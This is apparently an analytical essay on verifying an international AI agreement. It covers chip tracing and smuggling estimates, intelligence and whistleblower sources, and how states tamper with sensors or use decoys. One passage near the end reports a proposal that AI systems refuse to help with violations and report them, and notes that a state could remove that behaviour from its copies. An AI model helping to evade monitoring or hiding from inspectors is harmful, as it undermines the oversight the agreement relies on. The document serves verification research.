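The world total of 20.2 million is described as a count of chips, but the unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly 25 per cent of the world's total, which matches the 20.2 million only if both figures use the same unit. The number of physical chips is different, since one of Google's recent TPU chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

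Of the 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI treats as a single group. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI thinks the most important of these are probably "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, of which there are at least dozens. Others include projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that run their own servers, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

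An untraced chip is one that an outside researcher could not assign to a named owner. Nvidia or its distributors may well know who bought it. The chip may also still be on its way to a customer, because chip companies record a sale when they deliver to a server manufacturer, and the finished cluster can start running months later.

Some chips that appear untraced don't exist, and a monitor who takes the estimates at face value could end up looking for them. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not been properly subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated that category, and the world total, by about a million H100-equivalents.

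Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but does not try to establish who is using them or which country they are in. A chip owned by Microsoft counts as traced wherever it is and whoever is renting it. The 15.7 million traced chips therefore have known owners, but nobody has checked that they are all where they should be.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This seems too confident, because the bound holds only if the named owners still have their chips and the estimate of total production is nearly exact. Five per cent of 20.2 million is about a million, so another error the size of the Oracle one could double the remainder or reduce it to zero.

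The figures are also about a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. If the total stock has grown at the same rate since the end of 2025, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million in the third quarter. If outsiders still can't trace 22 per cent of the stock, that share is now about 9 million H100-equivalents.

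Customs records help show where AI chips are located. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on these records and domestic production, that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

### Why follow the chips

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain, "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Their main worry is that developers can increasingly distribute training across many separate sites. A monitor looking for large buildings could miss a training run split this way, but every chip in it would still have come from one of a few factories. They add that chips are closer than buildings to the activity an agreement would regulate.

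Scher and Thiergart would begin by locating the chips, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories. Cameras could then confirm that the chips stay put. Alternatively, new chips could report their own location, which a monitor would check by timing how quickly they respond to servers in known places. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

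According to Koopmanschap and Barten, if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the search for hidden chips is needed only when the agreement begins. Growth in the total stock would also shrink the share of chips sold before the agreement. If the stock doubled every nine months, they would make up a quarter of it after eighteen months, although an agreement to limit AI might well slow that growth.

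All of this depends on preventing people from diverting chips between the factory and the customer. American export controls provide some evidence of how hard that is. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so investigators have had four years of practice in finding chips that are not at their recorded locations. The comparison with a treaty is imperfect, because China never agreed to these rules and the known smugglers are mostly companies and brokers.

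### The Supermicro servers

The largest case so far involves Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. In early 2026 the US Department of Justice charged several of its employees with diverting 2.5 billion dollars' worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. The buyer on paper was an intermediary that prosecutors call Company-1. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China through brokers, and specify 510 million dollars' worth that arrived there in April and May 2025. The charges were unproven when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026.

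The case rests partly on the indictment's claim that Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" as many servers as it bought. This is the same subtraction as before, but it is far more convincing for a single customer because an investigator can measure both its purchases and its capacity.

The charges became public between seven and thirteen months after the shipments of April and May 2025. If those shipments contained the same mix of chips as the whole scheme, they amounted to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the illustrative run of 10²⁵ operations in ten days. The chips probably went to many buyers and never formed one cluster, but a state that had bought them all would have finished the run long before the charges became public.

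The government knew earlier than the date of the indictment suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had already put a hold on shipments to Company-1, and Epoch AI notes a long gap between that hold and the indictment. Prosecutors need a case that will hold up at trial, whereas an intelligence agency can act on suspicion. A government monitoring for such activity would therefore detect it earlier than the public record suggests, though nobody outside government can say how much earlier.

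The same method can be inconclusive, as it was for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, or in a warehouse awaiting installation. Epoch AI includes them in its list of allegations, but its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined the company's opaque ownership and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

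National trade statistics are even more ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached 1.87 billion dollars in March 2025, up from 402 million a year earlier. Malaysia might have been building its own data centres or passing the machines on. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese records of the trade between them is more informative. According to Epoch AI, China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than 3 billion dollars of smuggled chips. It published the finding in September 2026, up to two years and eight months after the shipments.

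The incriminating figure in that comparison came from Chinese customs. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers had little reason to conceal them from their own government. If the Chinese government had a covert programme, it could stop publishing the figure.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The known allegations add up to only about 282,000. To estimate the rest, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. They drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. A detection rate of 25 per cent multiplies the confirmed cases by four, and a rate of 80 per cent by only 1.25.

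They also made a separate estimate of the Chinese resale market from the number of vendors and how much each one sells, following an approach by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). This estimate came out somewhat higher. CNAS (2025) had found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Resale markets are partly visible because sellers have to advertise to find customers, whereas a ministry buying chips for itself would not have to.

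### Could a monitor find 98.5 per cent?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *Plan A*, which imagines the United States and China taking joint control of AI chips. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of the plan, explains that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

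Epoch AI can name the owner of 78 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and its database of sites covers about 46 per cent. These figures don't refute the estimate, because *Plan A* assumes powers that Epoch AI lacks. Both governments would order the chip companies to open their records and send in inspectors. With that access, most of the neoclouds and laboratories in the "Other" category would probably be easy to find.

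Smuggled chips are a bigger problem. They make up roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity on Epoch AI's median estimate. The manufacturer's records list them as going to somebody else, so customer records alone would not lead a monitor to them. Even if the monitor located every chip that China bought legally or made itself, it would have to find more than 95 per cent of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5 per cent of the Chinese total. Inspectors with access to Chinese buyers would find more of them than journalists have, but a government planning to cheat would choose these chips for its covert programme.

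The records of American and Taiwanese companies also leave out chips that China makes. For now the gap is small, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. *Plan A* would put auditors in Chinese factories too, so the gap matters mainly if China doesn't let them in.

The estimate is plausible if both governments want the count to succeed, but it looks too high if China had prepared to cheat. Even if the estimate is right, the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 30,000 of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents China had at the end of 2025, again enough for the illustrative run in about ten days. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's answer that a reserve of this size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

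### Permits, purchases, jobs and papers

Large construction projects generate paperwork. A permit document gave the flow of cooling water at Google's Omaha site, and the lack of a permit started the dispute in Memphis. But the Federation of American Scientists warns against relying only on permits and company publications, and much of the paperwork that analysts use is American. A Federal Reserve note (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque, and its chart of planned clusters omits China. A monitor whose experience is with American data centres would probably overestimate what the same methods can find in China.

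Chinese public bodies publish some of their purchases. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions had acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the proper credentials. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, the group also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

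These quantities are tiny compared with Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling. C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the real volume, because it could count only chips that a document explicitly mentions. Procurement records are good for identifying the buyers of restricted chips and their intermediaries, but nearly useless for measuring how many chips a country has.

Hiring leaves weaker traces. A job advertisement for engineers who can train large models could come from any AI company, so it is little evidence of a covert programme unless something else is odd, such as the employer claiming to run a warehouse. Smaller sites also need fewer staff. Only two of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where researchers work.

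Scientific papers show who works with whom. Strider (2025), an American company that sells intelligence drawn from public data, examined 318 organisations directly involved in China's AI data centres. It found that 28 had collaborated on AI research since 2017 with partners in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. Of those, 18 had also worked with research institutes affiliated with the Chinese military. A joint paper is solid evidence that two groups know each other, but it doesn't show what either is doing in a data centre. When a team stops publishing, the reason is also hard to determine, because its members could have joined a secret programme or a company that doesn't publish its results.

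### Military ties in China's build-out

The best-known inference from such records appears in Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). SCSP, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. The researchers identified 856 organisations with a stake in China's AI data centres, made up of 318 direct participants and their parent companies and owners. They found that 88 had at least one documented tie to the Chinese military, the defence industry or an organisation under US sanctions. According to Strider, this suggests the build-out "was intended to serve military objectives from the beginning".

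The count may well be accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. To interpret the figure of 88 out of 856, or about 10 per cent, a monitor has to know how common such ties are among similar Chinese organisations that have nothing to do with AI. Large state-owned builders, telecoms operators and electronics firms have many customers, and some of those customers will be military. If about 10 per cent of the organisations behind China's railways or ordinary data centres also have such ties, the likelihood ratio is close to one and a monitor can't infer anything about purpose from the finding. Strider's announcement of the report includes no such comparison.

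The definition of a tie is also broad. One link of any of three kinds is enough, and the link need not involve the data centre. A parent company that makes radar in one division would count even if its subsidiary only pours concrete. By a similar standard, the American build-out would also look military, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

"From the beginning" is a claim about what Chinese planners intended some years ago, and a count of business relationships can't establish that. Strider and SCSP's own report contains an ordinary explanation for much of the construction. It describes the "East Data, West Compute" policy, which dates from 2020, as the main way China has pursued its goals for computing infrastructure. The armed forces might well use and benefit from what a civilian policy builds, but this policy would have produced a large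 build-out even without them.

The 88 names are still useful as a list of places to look. Strider counted 207 AI data centres with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating. A monitor could check which of these data centres the 88 organisations own or supply, and whether any of the contracts have a military customer. A confirmed military data centre would not necessarily breach the reference agreement, because the agreement does not forbid armies from training models.

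## Intercepted communications and human sources

Satellite images and power records can lead a monitor to a large cluster, but they rarely show who controls it, what it is for or whether the current run is forbidden. The people who work on the project know some of this, and they discuss it, write it down and keep it on computers. A rival state can intercept their messages, copy their files, recruit one of them or hope that somebody comes forward.

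### What these sources add

An intercepted negotiation between a ministry and a data centre's operator might establish that the Chinese armed forces had commissioned the site, which Strider's count of military ties could not. An accountant may know who pays for a site that a shell company owns. An engineer at a declared data centre may know that the job running on half the chips is missing from the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that intercepts and human sources can also be used to judge how capable a secret AI system is. Only insiders know what an unreleased model can do, because outsiders cannot try it out.

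International inspectors also need this kind of information. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

Each source tends to go wrong in its own way.

| Source | What it could reveal | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Signals intelligence | Orders, plans, who contacts whom | Analysts misread a fragment because they lack the context that the speakers share |
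| Cyber collection (copying files from the other side's computers) | Training logs, code, budgets, the model itself | Analysts take a plan or a test for something that happened |
| Recruited agent | Current work, ownership, intentions | An agent who has lost access, or wants more money, embellishes or invents |
| Defector | People, sites, the history of a project | The knowledge stops at the date of departure, and a dramatic story may earn a better welcome |
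| Whistleblower | A specific breach | A sincere person sees part of a project and mistakes permitted work for forbidden work |
| Interview with a researcher | Contradictions with what the state declared | Well-rehearsed liars pass, and nervous honest people look evasive |

Intercepts and human sources are prone to different errors, so one can sometimes correct the other. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs agents), imagines a state that uses AI to generate ten fake telephone calls for every real one. An interception service would have the content of all the calls but could not tell which were real. An agent inside the organisation might know that a certain call was real without knowing what was said.

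### The attack that did not happen

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. American listening posts had picked up signs of the attack beforehand. On the night of 4 August the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, concluded that no attack took place that night. He wrote his study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, for a classified NSA journal in 2001, and the agency released it in 2005.

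The first mistake came before the supposed battle, when analysts wrongly guessed the purpose of a real North Vietnamese instruction. A listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, had intercepted the instruction, which told several boats to prepare for military operations, and analysts warned that the boats might attack the destroyers. Two of the boats were patrol craft that carried no torpedoes. Further messages concerned fuel and towing, and Hanyok concluded that the boats were trying to salvage the torpedo boats damaged on 2 August.

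The second mistake was worse because it seemed to confirm the first. In another intercept, a North Vietnamese boat reported on a fight with American forces. In the NSA's translation, the North Vietnamese had shot down two planes and sacrificed "two ships", so it read like a report on the battle that had just ended. A listening post in the Philippines had translated a similar passage as the sacrifice of two "comrades". Hanyok thought that the message probably described the fight on 2 August, and that the NSA's version might have combined two separate intercepts. He could not settle the matter because the original Vietnamese text was missing from the files.

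There was good reason to doubt the reports at the time. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, cabled within hours that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of them, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. Officials in Washington gave more weight to the intercepts. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes the same day, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia.

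The NSA also left most of the contrary evidence out of its reports. According to Hanyok, its summaries, including a final one in October, omitted nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts, among them those about the salvage work. He could not establish why the agency was so selective. The listening posts also intercepted no radio traffic for an attack on 4 August comparable to that of 2 August, when the North Vietnamese had tracked the *Maddox* and sent orders by radio before attacking.

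Three simple checks would have exposed the error: comparing both translations with the original, asking which battle the message described, and looking for the other messages a real attack would have produced. An analyst who intercepts an order to "start the large run tonight" would need to make similar checks. The run might be a test of the cooling system, or a permitted run the state had already declared. If the run were forbidden, there should be other messages about data, staff and equipment failures in the weeks around it.

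The comparison with 1964 is limited because the listening posts then were following short radio messages between boats. An AI project can use encrypted links and fibre-optic cables, or keep its staff and chips in one building, so a lack of suspicious traffic would be weaker evidence that nothing was happening. The vocabulary is also more specialised, and Mulligan doubts that case officers without training would recognise valuable information about AI. But a monitor who suspects a data centre usually has more time to assess the evidence than an admiral who believes his ships are under fire.

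### A true warning: the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of engineers, factories and front companies. American and British intelligence spent years infiltrating the network. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, said in a February 2004 speech that American spies had penetrated it and identified its scientists, companies, finances and factories on three continents.

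One probable source was Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who oversaw production at a Malaysian factory of parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had worked with American intelligence and tipped it off about a shipment to Libya. The CIA has not publicly confirmed his account, so it is unclear how much American intelligence relied on him.

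The shipment was on the *BBC China*, a German-owned cargo ship that had left Dubai and passed through the Suez Canal. In October 2003, German and Italian authorities had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials opened five containers and found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. It had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure does not fully explain the decision, but it made the programme much harder to deny.

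The warning was easy to test because it named a ship that inspectors could stop. They could check whether the parts in the containers matched the report, so nobody had to judge whether the informant seemed honest. The agencies could also compare the report with what they already knew about the factory and its customers.

Even this success was late and incomplete. Khan's network had been supplying Iran since the late 1980s. The Butler review, an official British inquiry published in 2004, explains that the agencies delayed closing the network so that they could discover its full extent, which meant letting some of the trade continue. The search at Taranto also missed a container of centrifuge parts. It stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, and the Libyans reported it themselves.

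For AI, the nearest equivalent is a tip about a shipment of undeclared chips. Inspectors could open the crates and check the serial numbers against the manufacturer's records. But chips have many innocent uses, unlike centrifuge parts of that design, which have hardly any, so a seizure would show only that somebody had broken the rules on declaring chips. If the tip were about a training run inside a declared data centre, there would be no shipment to inspect, and the informant would have to point to a log, a piece of code or a particular set of machines.

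### A false warning: Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi arrived in Germany and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build truck-mounted laboratories in which Iraq could produce biological weapons. He was code-named Curveball, and between January 2000 and September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on his account. In 2005 an American presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that the claim about mobile laboratories in the October 2002 intelligence estimate rested almost entirely on him.

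The laboratories did not exist. In 2011 Janabi told The Guardian that he had invented them because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

The commission's report describes several checks that American agencies skipped or explained away:

- **Access to the source.** The Germans would not let American intelligence question him. One American official met him, in May 2000, and came away with doubts. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed on the reports without trying to establish whether he was truthful.
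- **The site.** Janabi described trucks entering and leaving a particular building. Satellite images showed a wall across the route. Analysts suggested that the wall was temporary or that Iraq had put it there to deceive them.
- **Other sources.** The estimate cited three more informants. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator, in May 2002, but had not withdrawn his report.
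- **Warnings from the Germans.** In the autumn of 2002 a German official told a senior CIA officer that Curveball might be a fabricator. CIA officials later disagreed about who had heard of this before the war.

UN inspectors visited the building in February 2003 and found the wall, but no sign of biological weapons work. After the invasion, American investigators learned that Janabi had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the laboratories. His employment records would have been harder to get before the war, but the wall had been visible since 2001.

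Tinner and Janabi, the source known as Curveball, cannot simply be classed as a good source and a bad one. Tinner was making parts for a secret weapons programme, which hardly suggests honesty, and Janabi was a real chemical engineer who gave plenty of plausible detail. The Khan investigators had a report that could have failed a test, and it passed. When Janabi's account failed a test, the analysts reinterpreted the test. If analysts treat a missing laboratory as evidence of good concealment, no observation can clear the accused state.

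AI might make it easier for informants to fabricate reports. Mulligan warns that an informant could give a language model the names, organisation charts and past reports he knows, and ask for a convincing new report. AI could also forge photographs and documents, which previously took the resources of an intelligence service. (An informant whom the other side controls is a different problem, because a whole security service then helps to keep the story consistent.) If an informant claims that a secret cluster exists, the sensible response is to ask for details that he could not have guessed and that somebody else can check, such as the building's power supply or the serial numbers of a few servers.

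### Proposals for AI

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a state is complying with a ban on AI research. Breaking such a ban leaves less physical evidence than breaking other AI restrictions. Eight of the methods deal with covert projects. Scher informally ranks whistleblowers as the first priority and intelligence gathering as the second, and thinks these two would probably be the most effective ways to detect a covert project.

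The details come partly from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works. The institute believes that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban large training runs and research that would make AI more capable, which goes much further than the reference agreement.

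The draft would protect anyone who reports a breach in good faith, including contractors, suppliers and officials, along with their families. Confidentiality agreements could not be enforced against them. States would have to offer them asylum and safe passage, and punishing them would breach the treaty. American and Chinese interviewers could question researchers who used to work on forbidden topics or now work on related ones, and the researcher's own government could watch for misconduct. The treaty body could also track where these researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

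An interview with a government official in the room is unlikely to produce a confession. Baker and colleagues propose a more private arrangement:

1. The inspecting side secures a building near the AI developer's offices.
2. The developer sends relevant employees there regularly, and every visit lasts equally long, so that nobody can identify an informant by the time he spends inside.
3. The employee reads the parts of the state's declaration that concern his own work, on a computer whose screen neither side's representatives can see.
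4. He tells the inspectors whether the declaration matches what he knows, without handing over code or models.

The third step deals with the serious problem that an engineer working on a forbidden run may not know it is forbidden, because he has never seen what his government declared. The state could also keep the most knowledgeable people away from inspectors or send impostors. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could compare the visitors with publication records and test whether they know what their job requires. Publication records would not help if the members of a secret project had never published.

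Lie detectors would add little for now. Scher puts them near the bottom of the list for covert projects and acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Mulligan cites a laboratory system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest researchers if it were equally accurate for both groups.

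Rewards have a similar difficulty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to, and Scher calls this a direct model. But a state with a covert programme is unlikely to pay a fine that could be shared, so another government would have to fund the reward. Scher and colleagues concede that this could look like paying people to betray their country. A reward can also attract fabricated claims like Curveball's. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after someone has independently confirmed the allegation.

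### The laws in force

Two whistleblower laws already cover AI specifically. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has extended the general protection for whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 has protected some employees at developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. It covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or a manager. It also requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

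Both laws help employees report a company to their own authorities, but they offer little to someone exposing a covert state programme. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's whistleblower rules do not override laws on classified information. California cannot protect someone who gives federal secrets to a foreign government. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data that bear on national security, so a researcher who described a secret cluster to American inspectors would risk prosecution as a spy. A treaty would have to create new protections, and the cheating government would be responsible for enforcing them at home. Asylum is therefore the most valuable part of the MIRI draft, but it helps only people who can leave the country.

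### Would frightened researchers speak up?

Scher and colleagues argue that people involved in a secret AI project may be afraid of what they are building, and that a safe way to report it would make them more likely to do so. Mulligan argues that some AI researchers care little about whether America or China wins but worry a great deal about extinction, and that case officers should appeal to that worry when recruiting them as agents.

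In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about the risks of AI. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries and found that at least 87 per cent acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive for 27 per cent, although rewards were rarely available.

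But both groups include only people who spoke out. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful and famous cases, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of witnesses stay silent. The open letter concerned private companies in countries with a free press, and even so, the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Fear of AI could also lead a researcher to join a covert programme rather than expose it, if he believes that the first country to build superintelligence will control the world and is afraid that the rival has a covert programme too.

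Whistleblowers often face retaliation even when no hostile state is involved. Between 57 and 67 per cent of those in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it, and 13 per cent received death threats. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona, is a closer parallel to an insider in a covert AI programme. He photographed the site, left his job in 1985 and took his story to The Sunday Times in London, which had nuclear experts examine it before publishing in October 1986. By then Israeli agents had lured him to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and any colleague tempted to follow him would have known this. Israel had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu did not expose a breach of it, but he acted out of conviction and the state secret he revealed was true.

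The size of the team matters as much as its members' courage. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and Google credited 1,254 for the first Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of reporting a breach within a year, then

probability of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Nobody has measured *p*, so the values here are invented for illustration. If each of 287 people has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the probability that at least one does is 94 per cent. With 20 people it is 18 per cent. If the state chooses loyal staff and watches them closely, so that each person's chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the probabilities drop to 25 and 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they share an employer and have all seen someone punished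 for talking.

A new data centre involves many more potential witnesses than a forbidden run in a declared one. Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance workers, chip and power suppliers, and finance and procurement staff, none of whom need to understand AI to notice something strange. A forbidden run mainly involves researchers, officials and those who manage the cluster. Secret research may involve hardly anyone. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large projects but admit that it could miss a few researchers with ordinary hardware.

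Reports may also come too late. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for a three-year fraud, but a training run can finish in less time. If each of 287 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report during the illustrative 29-day run on 10,000 chips would be only about 20 per cent. The chance is higher if they know about the plan while the data centre is being built, which can take two years.

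Automation is likely to make all of this harder, because if AI systems take over most of the research, a covert programme will need fewer people who might object. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but a state could remove that behaviour from its own copies. They add that the state would need someone to remove it, and that this person could still disclose the violation.

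## Tampering with sensors and imagery

A monitor can check an informant's report against cameras and meters, but somebody may have tampered with those too. To count the cooling fans at a suspect data centre, an analyst needs the fans to be visible, a camera to record them, a link to carry the image, an archive to store it, and a person or program to interpret it. A state could interfere at any of these stages.

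| Stage | What a state could change | How the change might show | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Camouflage, the timing of work, decoys | Heat, power use or deliveries do not fit the picture | Several kinds of sensor, observation at irregular times |
| Instrument | A covered lens, a bypassed meter, a dazzled satellite | A broken seal, or a sudden change in the readings | Tamper-evident casing |
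| Transmission | Blocked, delayed or substituted data | Missing serial numbers, signatures that do not match | Numbered and digitally signed records |
| Archive | Edited or deleted old images | Copies held elsewhere differ | Copies with several parties |
| Software | A classifier that overlooks a site, or accepts a synthetic image | People who check a random sample disagree with the program | Human checks, a second program |

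How many stages of monitoring a state can tamper with depends on who controls the equipment. When the United States photographs a site from its own satellite, it controls everything from the camera onwards, so the watched state can do little except rearrange the scene or interfere with the satellite. A power meter that inspectors leave inside a data centre, however, spends months in the possession of the state it is meant to monitor.

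### India's nuclear tests of May 1998

India tested a nuclear device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, in 1974, so American intelligence knew where to look for the next test. In late 1995 it detected preparations there. American diplomats protested, and India called off the test. The protest may also have taught India what American satellites could see, as Best noted in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998), a report for Congress.

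India's army engineers hid their next preparations for a nuclear test more carefully. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* (2001), they did much of the work at night and returned heavy equipment to the same parking spot at dawn, so that it would seem not to have moved. They shaped piles of sand like the surrounding dunes and covered their cables with soil and native plants. Diamond's *India able to evade satellites* (1998) reports that Indian officials meanwhile told the Americans, in 20 high-level contacts, that they had no immediate plans to test.

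India detonated three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May. Foreign seismic stations recorded the first explosions, but the US government had received no warning. One analyst apparently spotted suspicious activity about six hours beforehand and was still waiting for someone to review his findings when India announced the tests. In *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998), a Senate aide asked what the failure implied for verifying the nuclear test ban treaty then before the Senate.

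Some of India's success may have been luck. George Tenet, the CIA director, told lawmakers that India had chosen a season of sandstorms to blind the satellites. The Nuclear Weapon Archive attributes the timing to scheduling instead. The scientists needed 30 days' notice, and India's president, who did not know about the plan, was abroad until 10 May, so 11 May was the earliest practical date.

Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report was still classified when Richelson (2006) published a list of its recommendations in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, but Jeremiah had explained his main conclusions at a press conference. He put much of the blame on American assumptions. India's new governing party had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons, but neither intelligence officers nor policymakers believed it would accept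 the economic cost. A CIA paper of 13 April suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

Jeremiah also criticised poor coordination between agencies and a shortage of people to read the images, with only one analyst regularly assigned to the task. When he had ten analysts review the evidence for about five days, they pieced together signs that something might be happening, though he cautioned that similar activity had gone on at the site for years. Asked how much this was an American failure and how much an Indian success, he answered, "About equal." Tenet (1998), in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence*, accepted all the recommendations. Some were not new. The review of the missed 1974 test had also blamed low priority and poor communication, and Richelson calls the two assessments "strikingly similar".

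A covert data centre would be harder to hide by these methods, because a 100-megawatt building, unlike a bulldozer, cannot be moved back before dawn. Night work is more useful for hiding chip deliveries to an existing building. However, the Americans learned from seismic stations within hours that they had missed something, whereas monitors would get no comparable signal after a secret training run.

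### Decoys

Press reports claimed that India had also staged missile-test preparations to distract the Americans. Jeremiah gave these reports little credence, but a state could use decoys to provoke false alarms, and this would be worthwhile because inspections are scarce. Suppose an agreement allows three challenge inspections a year, the number Khrushchev offered in 1963, and a state surrounds its one hidden cluster with nine convincing decoys. Inspectors who cannot tell the ten sites apart have a 70 per cent chance of missing the cluster that year and finding only empty halls. Other governments may then be reluctant to support a fourth request, and the accused state can say that the inspections were a pretext for spying.

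Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, so a decoy consisting of an empty hall with cooling towers is comparatively cheap. Fooling a thermal camera costs more, because the decoy has to give off real heat. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 100 megawatts of heaters for a month would cost about 4.3 million dollars. A large state could afford that at a few sites, although it would divert electricity from its own industry. Staff, network cables and years of chip purchases are harder to fake convincingly. A monitor that can carry out only a few inspections should therefore save them for sites where unrelated kinds of evidence agree.

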